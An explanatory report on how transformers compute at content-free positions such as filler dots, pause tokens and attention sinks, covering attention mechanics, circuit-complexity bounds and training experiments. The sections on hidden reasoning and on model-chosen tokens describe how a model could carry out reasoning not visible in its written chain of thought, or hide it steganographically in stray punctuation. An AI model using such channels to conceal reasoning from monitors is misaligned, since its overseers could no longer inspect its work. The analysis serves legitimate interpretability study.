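# How transformers compute on tokens without meaning, from filler and pause tokens to attention sinks

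## What an empty token gives a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items and can draw on the other items when processing each one. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and their items are tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Most tokens in a prompt carry information about the task, but some carry none, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, or a marker that opens every prompt. The model still runs the same computation on these tokens as on any others, and some models answer more accurately when a row of dots comes before the answer.

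*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tests models on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Each prompt contains a question, then filler such as a row of dots, then "Answer:", and the model has to produce the number immediately, without writing out any steps. Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. Understanding what the dots could contribute requires knowing what happens inside the model at a dot.

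### Vectors, layers and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each token occupies a position, or slot, in the sequence. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. The model also receives a signal of each token's position, without which it would have little to distinguish a hundred identical dots from one another.

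Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to a position's vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to memory. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

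Attention is the only route from one position to another, so it decides what a dot can contribute. It works through several parallel units, or heads. In each head the model computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, the head multiplies *t*'s query with the key of each position *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into weights. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

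$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that number. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights add up to one. Suppose the colon in "Answer:" has a scaled score of 2 with "Mozart" and 0 with two other tokens. The exponentials are about 7.4, 1 and 1, so "Mozart" gets 79% of the weight and the other two get about 11% each. In a head of this type, the weights add up to 100% even when no token in the sequence has anything useful for it.

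The sum runs only over positions up to *t*, a restriction called the causal mask. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the mask, a position could read the token it is supposed to predict.

The mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values at an earlier position, so the software can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. This speeds up text generation, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes. The cache also matters for empty tokens, because the stored keys and values are the only way anything computed at a dot can reach the answer.

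### What a row of dots adds

The first dot after the Mozart question starts with the same vector as any other dot. In the first layer, a head's query at that position matches some of the question's tokens, and their values are added to the dot's residual stream, so its vector now depends on the question. Higher layers can gather more information from the question and from earlier dots, and the feed-forward networks can transform it. In some later layer, the vector might encode the number 35. A head at the colon can then read the 35 in any layer above that, leaving only the addition to be done.

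In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that has seen *K* tokens works with *K* vectors per layer before it picks the next token, however hard that token is to predict. They regard this limit as arbitrary. Adding *M* extra tokens gives the model *K* + *M* vectors per layer and adds almost no parameters.

In a model with *L* layers, *k* dots add *k* × *L* internal vectors. DeepSeek V3, an openly released model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the two main models in Brauer and colleagues' experiments. It has 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A hundred dots, at one token each, therefore add 6,100 vectors, or about 44 million numbers.

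That figure is too high for two reasons. The first layer computes its keys and values from the bare token, before any attention, so they are the same for every question. That leaves about 6,000 vectors that can depend on Mozart. The answer position also doesn't read those vectors in full, because DeepSeek V3 caches a compressed form with 576 numbers per position per layer. The colon can therefore draw on about 3.5 million numbers, which is still far more than a two-digit age requires.

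The position at "Mozart" comes before "plus 93", so the mask prevents it from using that part of the question. If the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits the bare prompt in the obvious way, only the question mark, "Answer" and the colon can draw on the whole question. Adding the dots raises the number of positions that can work on the complete problem from three to 103.

Extra tokens give a transformer room for more computation, but the model may not use it. Before running their experiments, Goyal and colleagues considered that a model might skip over the extra tokens, or that uninformative tokens might drown out informative ones. Whether a given model benefits has to be tested, and the results vary a good deal between models.

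Chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, adds positions as dots do, but it also feeds each output back into the model. If the model writes "Mozart died at 35", the 35 produced at the top layer becomes the input at the next position, where every layer can process it. At a dot in a fixed prompt, the top layer's prediction is discarded, because the next token is another dot regardless. Goyal and colleagues estimate that *M* written tokens in a model with *L* layers allow roughly *M* × *L* steps in sequence. Extra tokens with ignored outputs leave the sequence at *L* steps and add only parallel work. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) compares immediate answers, dots and CoT, and concludes that dots help with some parallel problems but cannot replace written steps on all serial ones.

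### What "empty" means

A token sequence is empty, as the term is used here, if it is the same whatever the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) apply this test to 17 types of filler, including counting numbers, digits of pi and lists of animals. Even their "random" numbers are one fixed series reused for every problem. A list of animals means something to a reader of English, but it is still empty because nobody could learn from it which problem came before or what the answer is.

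By the same test, a repeated question is not empty, because its text changes from problem to problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested the same models with repeats of the problem and with counting numbers, which lengthen the prompt in much the same way but stay the same for every problem.

The definition applies to the token, not to the vectors at its position. The prompt's author fixes the filler in advance, so the model can't encode information in it, and anything specific to the question is in the internal vectors. People new to the subject often confuse the two. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wondered whether the model was encoding information in the filler itself, perhaps as a binary code of white space. The distinction is less clear when a model writes its own dots and decides how many to write,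 since the number of dots could then vary with the question.

An empty sequence can still act as a cue. Greenblatt's standard prompt told the model that the counting numbers were there "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". That sentence is the same for every problem and contains no information about any of them, but a model may still respond to it as an instruction. Cues can also reduce accuracy. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B lists of animals, fruits or colours before multiplication answers, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The drops coincided with the model abandoning the short answer format and producing long outputs. A list of fruits contains no information about the product of two numbers, but it is evidence of what sort of text comes next.

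### Four kinds of empty token

Separate lines of research have given empty tokens different names. In the four rows below, a vision transformer is a transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, and an attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little meaning.

| Kind | Who inserts it | Where it stands | Did the model train with it? | What researchers think it holds |
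|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler token | The prompt's author, or sometimes the model | Between question and answer | Usually not for this purpose | Intermediate results, on some tasks |
| Pause token | The developers, who add it to the vocabulary | After the prompt; at random places in pretraining text | Yes, with its outputs ignored | Extra working towards the next token |
| Register token | The developers | Alongside the image patches in a vision transformer | Yes | Working values, which the model discards at the output |
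| Attention sink | Usually nobody; the token is already there | Usually first in the sequence | The pattern forms in ordinary training | Very little; it absorbs spare attention |

These categories are not perfectly distinct. Pfau and colleagues trained small models to use dots, so their dots resemble pause tokens. An attention sink is empty only if its token is the same for every question, which includes a fixed opening marker but not the first word of the user's question.

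### Storing results and regulating attention

An empty position can affect an answer in two different ways, and a gain in accuracy does not show which one caused it.

One use of an empty token is to store results. The vector at a filler dot comes to hold information specific to the question, such as Mozart's age at death, which the model reads at the answer position. This report calls such work question-specific computation, meaning computation at an empty position whose result depends on the question and feeds into the answer.

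The other use is to regulate attention, which requires no such result. In the earlier example, the head at the colon had scores of 2, 0 and 0. If we add ten dots that each score 0, the exponentials sum to about 19.4 instead of 9.4, and the weight on "Mozart" drops from 79% to 38%. If the values at the dots are close to zero, the head's output shrinks by roughly half and otherwise stays the same. The dots weaken the head's effect without holding any information about Mozart. Attention sinks seem to work similarly. Brauer and colleagues describe them as absorbing excess attention weight rather than carrying information, and distinguish them from filler tokens for that reason.

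The two accounts make different predictions. Suppose a researcher replaces the cached keys and values at the dots after the Mozart question with those at the dots after "the age at which Bach died plus 93". Bach died at 65, so if the dots store the age, the swap should push the model from 128 towards 158. If they only regulate attention, Bach's dots should work as well as Mozart's, and the answer should stay at 128. Brauer and colleagues ran swaps like this, and the model moved towards the other question's answer.

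A researcher can also block the dots from attending to the question. The dots then can't store information about it, so any remaining gain must have another source. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples and the filler could not attend to anything before it. They suggest that shifts in attention or position may be the cause. The two groups' results come from different models and tasks and don't contradict each other, but they mean that a gain from filler is not by itself evidence of hidden reasoning.

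### Why the place of a token matters

The causal mask makes it possible to test what the dots do without access to the model's internals, by moving them in front of the Mozart question. Each dot can then draw only on the tokens before it, so its vectors in every layer are exactly the same whatever the question is. The question's tokens can still attend to the dots, so dots in front can act as a cue, shift the positions of later tokens or take up attention, but they cannot do any computation on the question.

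Brauer and colleagues found that filler before the question gave no gain on the tasks they tried, which is expected if the benefit comes from processing the question. Goyal and colleagues found that pause tokens were mostly more useful after the prompt than before it. Their result is weaker evidence because, in the set-up they describe, the model attends to the whole prompt in both directions, so a pause token at the front could still attend to the question.

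The argument also applies to the worked examples that experimenters often put at the top of a prompt, with their own rows of dots. Those dots come before the real question, so they can only show the model what format to expect. But vision transformers generally have no causal mask. A register token can attend to every patch of the image from anywhere in the sequence, so its position doesn't limit what it can hold.

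The most common attention sink in language models is the first position in a sequence, which the causal mask allows to attend only to itself. If that position always holds the same opening marker, its vectors are the same for every prompt, so later positions cannot get any prompt-specific information from it, however strongly they attend to it.

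## What extra positions can and cannot compute

Adding empty tokens, such as dots, after the question gives a transformer more vectors to work with but no more layers. Most of what theorists have proved about these tokens follows from that.

### Width and depth

Let $h_t^{(l)}$ be the vector at position *t* after layer *l*. The model computes it from the vectors that the layer below left at position *t* and at earlier positions:

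$$h_t^{(l)}=F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

A layer can't use its own output from another position, so information moves up at least one layer each time it moves between positions. Suppose the vector at the first dot encodes Mozart's age at death, 35, by layer 20. The second dot can use this number only from layer 21 onwards, which leaves 41 of DeepSeek V3's 61 layers for the rest of the problem. The first dot also has 41 layers left, so passing the number along adds no depth.

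The serial depth of a vector is the length of the longest chain of steps used to compute it, where each step needs the result of the previous one. If each layer counts as one step, the token vectors entering the first layer have depth 0, and each layer's output is at most 1 deeper than the deepest vector it reads. The answer comes out of layer *L*, so its depth is at most *L*. This limit doesn't depend on the number of positions, so adding even a million dots doesn't raise it.

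Filler adds width, meaning computations that run side by side, while chain of thought (CoT) also adds depth because each output token is fed back in as input. In a model with *L* layers, the position after a written token starts from depth *L* instead of 0, so after *T* written tokens the depth of the answer can reach (*T* + 1) × *L*. For DeepSeek V3, a hundred dots leave the maximum at 61 steps, while a hundred written tokens raise it to 6,161.

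### Circuits of fixed depth

A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a Boolean circuit, which is a network of logic gates whose wires carry ones and zeros. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates. Complexity theorists study how depth and size must grow as the input gets longer.

A problem is in the class AC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for every input length *n*, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC0 has the same rules but also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when more than a set number of their inputs are 1.

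The standard example of the difference is parity, whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The obvious circuit of ANDs and ORs lists every odd pattern, which means 8 patterns for four bits and 2²⁹⁹ for 300 bits. Theorists proved in the 1980s that every constant-depth circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs for parity must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of bits, so parity is outside AC0. A circuit with threshold gates can compute parity in two layers.

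Four dots can do the same job for the string 1, 0, 1, 1. In the first layer, a head at each dot gives equal weight to the four bits and gets their average, 0.75. The feed-forward network at dot *j* then checks whether the average is at least *j*/4, which means the string has at least *j* ones. The dots now hold 1, 1, 1 and 0. In the second layer, a head at the answer position combines them with alternating signs and gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. For 1, 0, 1, 0 the dots hold 1, 1, 0 and 0, the sum is 0, and the count is even. The model can compute all four dots in parallel, whereas writing out the running parity bit by bit (odd, odd, even, odd) requires the previous result at each step.

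### What filler can enumerate

An earlier theorem places ordinary transformers in TC0. If the numbers inside the model have about log *n* bits each, a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can simulate the model on *n* tokens. Pfau and colleagues extend this to filler. Adding $n^k$ dots makes the circuit's size polynomial in $n+n^k$, which is still polynomial in *n*, and doesn't change its depth. For example, if the circuit needed *N*³ gates for *N* tokens, adding *n*² dots would bring it to roughly *n*⁶ gates.

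So a polynomial number of dots can't take a transformer out of TC0. Dots may still help a lot with problems inside TC0, and Pfau and colleagues describe the likely gains in terms of quantifiers, the logical phrases "there is" and "for all". Their main example is the problem of deciding whether a list of digit pairs contains three that add up to 00 when we add each digit separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. This problem has three nested quantifiers (there is an *i*, there is a *j*, there is a *k*).

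For the list A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13, six dots are enough, one for each pair of items. In one layer, the dot for C and D attends to both and computes their sum, 35. Adding 75 to that sum gives 00, and in the next layer a head at the dot can match 75 to B. The dot for B and C and the dot for B and D lead to the same triple. The answer position then only has to detect that at least one dot has a match. Pfau and colleagues trained small models on longer versions of this task.

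With 12 items there are 220 triples but only 66 pairs, and attention handles the third item. The general method needs more dots because it gives every combination of values its own, so *k* quantifiers over *n* items take $n^k$ dots. Three quantifiers over 100 items take a million dots. The model must also compute which combination a dot represents from the dot's position, which requires remainder arithmetic on position numbers. Pfau and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether standard position signals allow this in general.

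The recipe works only if the list of combinations is fixed before the work starts. But people often choose what to examine next based on what they have just found. Pfau and colleagues call this instance-adaptive computation and point out that it doesn't fit the parallel structure of filler tokens.

### Exact results

The argument so far gives only an upper bound on what transformers with filler can compute. Pfau and colleagues left open whether transformers with filler can solve everything in TC0, or even everything in AC0. Two papers answered the question in 2025 under somewhat different assumptions. Both papers treat filler and pause tokens alike, as blank symbols after the input, which theorists often call "padding".

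London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, study transformers with a fixed number of layers and vectors whose length grows with log *n*, where *n* is the input length. With polynomially many pause tokens, these models compute exactly the functions in AC0 if their precision, the number of bits in each number inside the model, is constant. If precision grows with log *n*, they compute exactly the functions in TC0.

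London and Kanade prove that padded transformers can do this much by building a circuit out of pause tokens. Each gate and each wire gets its own token, and the position signals encode which gate connects to which. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer by copying the gates' values to the wires and then adding them up at the next gates. The circuit's layout is built into the position signals and weights in advance, so the proof shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training would find them.

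For constant precision, London and Kanade also prove that transformers without pause tokens compute strictly less than transformers with them. A given model without pause tokens corresponds to circuits whose size is at most some fixed power of *n*, and AC0 contains problems that need a higher power. This proof allows a separately designed model for every input length. If one simple procedure must generate the models for all lengths, the proven gap is weaker. It holds between models of the same fixed depth and requires more than polynomially many pause tokens.

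At logarithmic precision, current methods can't prove that there are problems in TC0 that a transformer can't solve without padding. Known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are barely above *n* wires, but simulating a single attention layer takes on the order of *n*² wires, because each position can attend to every other.

London and Kanade tested for the gap experimentally instead. They trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. When trained only on the final answer, no version did better than chance at any length, so they added "hints", which are labels for intermediate results. The version with pause tokens learned to predict at each one whether the string had at least *j* ones, as in the worked example above. Without pause tokens, the accuracy of a model with a causal mask had fallen to chance by 100 bits, while a model without the mask stayed nearly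 perfect up to about 200 bits. The masked model with pause tokens did better than both.

This fits the idea that the mask is a bottleneck, because without pause tokens only the last position has access to the whole string. But the masked model without pause tokens was also trained with different hints. No earlier position could count all the ones, so London and Kanade gave the model the running parity at each bit, a serial target that is hard for two layers. The experiment therefore varies the training scheme as well as the amount of space, which makes it better evidence about what models learn than about what they could compute.

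In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that padded transformers can compute everything in TC0, using a proof closer to the quantifier argument. Each padding token stands for one assignment of values to all *k* variables in a logical formula, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula. Their transformer has the same weights for every input length and uses averaging hard attention, in which a head splits all its attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens. Ordinary softmax attention can approximate this at a fixed length, but the approximation fails as inputs get longer.

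They also show that padding can compensate for the causal mask. A masked model can imitate an unmasked model with *L* layers by using *L* × *n* padding tokens, where *n* is the number of input tokens. The padding is divided into *L* blocks, each with one slot per input token, and each block attends to the entire previous block. Every slot therefore has access to information from the full input, with each block receiving it one layer after the previous block.

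The same paper shows exactly what padded transformers could compute with added depth. In a looped transformer, a block of layers runs several times before the model answers. If the number of repeats grows in proportion to $(\log n)^d$, padded transformers compute exactly $\mathrm{TC}^d$, the class of problems that threshold circuits solve with polynomial size and depth of that order. An example for *d* = 1 is graph connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. The algorithm starts with all pairs of points that share a link. In each round, it joins two pairs whenever the end of one is the start of the other. The maximum path length covered doubles every round, so ten rounds suffice for about 1,000 points. The padding tokens provide room for all the pairs, and the transformer carries out the rounds by repeating the block.

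Theoretical results about transformers are often sensitive to small modelling choices. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the results on padding depend on such choices by varying the assumptions one by one. With polynomial padding and at least about log *n* bits per position to tell positions apart, neither the type of attention nor the length of the vectors affects which problems the model can solve. Precision beyond log *n* bits adds nothing. Depth matters, and so does whether precision grows at all, because a model with constant precision can't count an unlimited number of items. Only the vectors computed during a run need the growing precision, so rounding the stored weights to fewer bits, a common way to save memory, doesn't by itself reduce the class of problems the model can solve.

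| Fixed number of layers, unless stated | What it can compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Constant precision, no padding | Less than AC0 | London and Kanade proved it for models designed separately for each length |
| Constant precision, polynomial padding | Exactly AC0 | Proved |
| Logarithmic precision, no padding | At most TC0 | Whether it falls short of TC0 is open |
| Logarithmic precision, polynomial padding | Exactly TC0 | Proved |
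| The same, with a block repeated about $(\log n)^d$ times | Exactly $\mathrm{TC}^d$ | Merrill and Sabharwal proved it |

Svete and colleagues conjecture that models without padding cannot compute everything that padded models can. They note that nobody has worked out the minimum padding for particular problems. The constructions use one token per gate, which could be far more than a trained model needs or anyone would put in a prompt.

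### Whether width can stand in for depth

In the blog post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, Brendan Long argued from the layer limit that Pfau and colleagues' experiments are better taken as evidence against long secret reasoning, although readers had compared the dots to a hidden chain of thought. Long's reason was that a model that replaces its written steps with dots loses the depth those steps provided. Long compared adding filler to making the existing layers bigger, whereas CoT adds new layers. Long acknowledged that some frontier models have over 100 layers, which leaves room for a fair amount of hidden serial work at any one position.

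The layer count is right, but one reply to Long's post pointed out that it doesn't determine which problems a model can solve. If a model needs six layers for one step of a problem, but only three when it spreads the work over a row of dots, the three layers it saves are free for later steps. Filler could therefore help with problems that look thoroughly serial to a person, unless even the shallowest possible computation needs more layers than the model has.

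Long's footnotes describe a way to make this trade. An instruction such as "work out *x*, then do whatever *x* calls for" can become "prepare for every possible *x*, then keep the one that applies". For the Mozart question, a model could use some dots to compute 93 plus each plausible age and others to retrieve the age itself. The last step would be to pick a sum instead of computing one. Whether any model does this has to be tested, and the number of combinations to prepare grows quickly. With ten possible results at each of five steps, there are 100,000.

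Some steps are also hard to rearrange because of where a model stores its knowledge. To answer "When was Obama's wife born?" without writing anything, the model has to retrieve her name in lower layers than those where it looks up her birth date. If the two facts are accessible only in the opposite order, more positions don't help, but writing the name down does, because the name then passes through all the layers again. One commenter on the post informally tested such questions and reported, without giving figures, that models did about equally badly with and without dots, and much better when they could state the name.

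Another objection is that a layer should not count as one step. Adding *N* numbers two at a time takes about log₂ *N* rounds, even when any number of additions can run at once, so a head that sums over 1,000 positions does in one layer what would take ten rounds of pairwise addition. By that measure, dots do increase serial depth, but very slowly. Doubling the number of dots adds about one round per layer, while doubling the number of written tokens roughly doubles the whole chain. The objection is correct about additions, but it makes little difference to Long's conclusion, because a sum cannot carry out a long chain of dependent decisions.

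### When the model picks the tokens

The limit of *L* steps applies when the tokens between question and answer don't depend on what the model computes, as when an experimenter puts a hundred dots in the prompt. If the model generates these tokens itself and they depend on its internal state, each one carries information from the top layer back to the bottom, and the limit is about *T* × *L* steps.

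A choice between two tokens is enough for a model to track whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Suppose the model works through the string one bit at a time, writing a full stop when the number of ones so far is even and a comma when it is odd. Each new position only has to combine the last mark with the next bit, so the string can be any length. The output would look like stray punctuation. Long's post mentions this possibility under the name steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text.

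The channel carries little information compared with the vectors inside the model. A choice between two marks carries at most one bit, and even a free choice from 100,000 tokens carries less than 17. If the model writes only dots and chooses how many, from 1 to 100, the length of the row carries at most about 6.6 bits in total. All of these sequences vary with the question, so none is empty by the definition in the previous section, but a reader who sees only one sequence can't easily tell that it varies.

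### Which limits rest on unproved assumptions

The layer limit follows from the wiring of the transformer. Neither it, the TC0 ceiling, nor the difference between AC0 and TC0 depends on a conjecture. London and Kanade also prove that width can't fully replace depth at constant precision: for any number of layers, some deeper transformer solves problems that transformers with that many layers can't solve with any polynomial number of pause tokens.

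Claims about particular problems often depend on unproven conjectures. Pfau and colleagues write that filler can't be expected to let transformers solve graph connectivity because the problem lies outside TC0, but nobody has proved that it does. The usual reason for believing it is the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth proportional to log *n* when each gate has at most two inputs. It contains every TC0 problem, since pairwise addition can replace a threshold gate. If the two classes were equal, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and enough filler dots could evaluate logical formulas of any size, a task theorists believe is outside TC0.

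The comparison with CoT also depends on an unproven assumption. Transformers that write polynomially many reasoning steps can solve every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. P contains TC0, and almost everyone expects it to be larger, but no one has proved this.

The separation of TC0 from NC1 appears to be still open in early December 2026. Older statements of what is open could easily be out of date, because AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory that autumn. The separation isn't among the theoretical computer science titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the results OpenAI released in October. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result is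 about circuits that add and multiply, which could be much weaker than circuits of logic gates. He thinks it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

Other results from the same months are a reason for caution about the conjectures themselves. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from this assumption. The refutation doesn't bear on TC0, but it shows that a hardness assumption can be false even after researchers have relied on it for decades.

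For any particular model, the number of layers matters more than these classes, which describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Determining connectivity in a network of 1,000 points takes about ten rounds of doubling. A 61-layer model is deep enough for that if each round takes no more than six layers, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. It would also need enough positions to hold the pairs, and weights that use them.

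## Training models to use filler and pause tokens

The theorems show that suitable weights exist for a transformer with dots, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on problems designed to need the extra positions.

### Sums of three

Their main problem is the one from the previous section, whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. It is a version of 3SUM, a standard problem in computer science, and the items can have any number of digits. The model has to answer "True" if the following holds, where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit of each sum:

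$$\exists\, i,j,k\ \text{(all different)}:\quad x_i+x_j+x_k\equiv \mathbf{0} \pmod{10}$$

The list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27 has six pairs, so six dots can share the work in the way the previous section described. After two layers, the dots could hold these results:

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | A and C | 74 | 36 | No |
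| 3 | A and D | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | B and C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B and D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C and D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

B, C and D add up to 00, so the answer is "True". If D were 28 instead of 27, no dot would have a matching item in the list, and the answer would be "False". Because a single digit can change the answer, approximate values for the items are not enough.

Pfau and colleagues trained a small version of Llama, Meta's open language model, with four layers and 34 million parameters. Half of the training sequences had the pair sums written out between the list and the answer as a chain of thought, and the other half had dots instead. They tested the model only on sequences with dots. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model to answer immediately, with five times as many passes through the 10 million training examples.

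With six items of three digits each, the model could learn the task with or without dots. Dots helped more as the lists got longer. At 12 items, the model with dots got 100% right and the model without them got 66%, a score Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. More digits per item had a similar effect. With eight items, a gap appeared once each item had six digits. Because even such a small model needed problems this complex before dots helped, Pfau and colleagues expected that adding whole numbers would be too simple for large models to benefit from filler. Some large models have since benefited from filler on arithmetic.

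Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots hold anything useful, which a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show. They took a model trained on 14 items with 184 dots, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. Fourteen items make 91 pairs, so a model that adds up each pair once should need only about half of the 184 dots.

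The retrained layer could have been computing the answer itself. A control test used ten one-digit items, a version that the model can solve without dots. On this version, the retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots, the smallest share tested. Extra dots therefore helped only on the problem that required them. This is good evidence that the frozen layers had put useful results at the dots, although it doesn't show that those results were pair sums.

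The second problem, 2SUM-Transform, asks how many pairs in a list add up to zero. A transformer can normally work this out without extra tokens, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the list by shifting every digit by its own amount. They chose among ten fixed sets of shifts and identified the set only in the last token of the input. For example, 17 and 93 add up to 00, but shifts of 3 and 5 for the first number and 6 and 1 for the second turn them into 42 and 54. The causal mask hides the last token from the positions that hold the items, so without extra tokens the model would have to do the computation at those positions for all ten sets.

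The model scored 93.6% with filler and 78.7% without it. A CoT that wrote out the undisguised items scored 95.1%, so filler achieved about nine tenths of the gain from written reasoning. These scores are the best of five runs, because results varied a lot. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%. The filler repeated the disguised items with dots in between, so it wasn't strictly empty and differed from problem to problem. It added no new information, but a position that starts with a copy of an item doesn't have to fetch it by attention.

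### Why the dots were hard to learn

The perfect score on 3SUM depended on the written pair sums in the training data. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with 14 items of three digits, accuracy stayed near 71% in all three runs, no better than a model without dots.

When a model trains only on sequences with dots, its only feedback is whether the final "True" or "False" was right. Nothing in the data indicates which pair the model should add at the fortieth dot, or that it should add a pair there. The sequences with written sums provide a label at each step. No sum depends on an earlier one, so a model that has learned to compute a sum such as 83 at a certain position can probably still compute it there when the tokens before it are dots.

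This explanation predicts that step-by-step reasoning should be poor training data for learning to use filler tokens, and Pfau and colleagues tested that too. They wrote a second kind of CoT that checks one digit at a time and continues only with the triples that pass. For A = 15, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13, the first digits of A, B and C add up to 0 modulo 10, so the chain goes on to their second digits, which add up to 2, and the triple fails. It then moves to B, C and D, which pass both checks. Dots can't do this kind of instance-adaptive computation in parallel.

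Models trained on a mixture of these chains and dots failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, the model reached more than 95% accuracy on lists of ten items, but it still got 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them. A language model that learns from ordinary written reasoning would likewise have to discover a parallel method that the text doesn't demonstrate.

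### From memory tokens to pause tokens

Researchers had trained models with blank tokens before the term "pause token" was used. In *Memory Transformer* (2020), Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues put learned "memory" tokens in front of a translation model's input. The model's encoder has no causal mask, so tokens at the front can collect information from the whole sentence. On German–English translation, 20 memory tokens raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 24.65 to 25.58.

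When Burtsev and colleagues removed the memory tokens from the trained model, its score dropped to 3.87, which they took as a sign that the tokens are critical when the model runs. But a model trained without memory tokens scores 24.65, so most of the drop must come from running the model in a form it wasn't trained for. Adding ten tokens to the usual 20 was almost as damaging, lowering the score to 7.51. The tokens' contribution is closer to the one-point gain over the model trained without them.

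Burtsev and colleagues trained the translation models from scratch. When they added memory tokens to BERT, a pretrained language model, performance improved on six of nine tasks.

Goyal and colleagues put the tokens after the question and used them in both main stages of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict general text, and finetuning is the shorter training on a particular task that follows. In pretraining, they inserted pause tokens at random places until pauses made up about a tenth of the text. The model reads the pauses but doesn't learn to write them, because the loss, the error that training reduces, skips every position where the next token is a pause:

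$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k\notin S}\log p\,(\tilde x_{k+1}\mid \tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_k),\qquad S=\{k:\ \tilde x_{k+1}\ \text{is a pause}\}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the text with the pauses inserted. Suppose the text is "Mozart died in Vienna", with two pauses after "in". The training loss excludes the model's outputs at "in" and at the first pause. At the second pause the model has to predict "Vienna", so it has two more positions than usual for computing that prediction. In finetuning, Goyal and colleagues added 10 or 50 pauses after each question and ignored the model's outputs until the last pause.

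Each stage can include or omit pauses, which gives four combinations. The scores below are for a one-billion-parameter model, using whichever of 10 or 50 pauses scored better. SQuAD tests question answering from a given passage, CommonSenseQA everyday knowledge, Natural Questions factual recall, GSM8K school maths, and HellaSwag predicting how a passage continues.

| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
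|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Goyal and colleagues found that using pause tokens in both pretraining and finetuning improved results on eight of nine tasks, all except HellaSwag. They report gains of 8 points on CommonSenseQA and 18 on SQuAD, though the SQuAD gain calculated from their detailed scores is 19.5. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between repeated finetuning runs. Those runs all started from the same pretrained model, so they don't show how much the result would change if pretraining were repeated.

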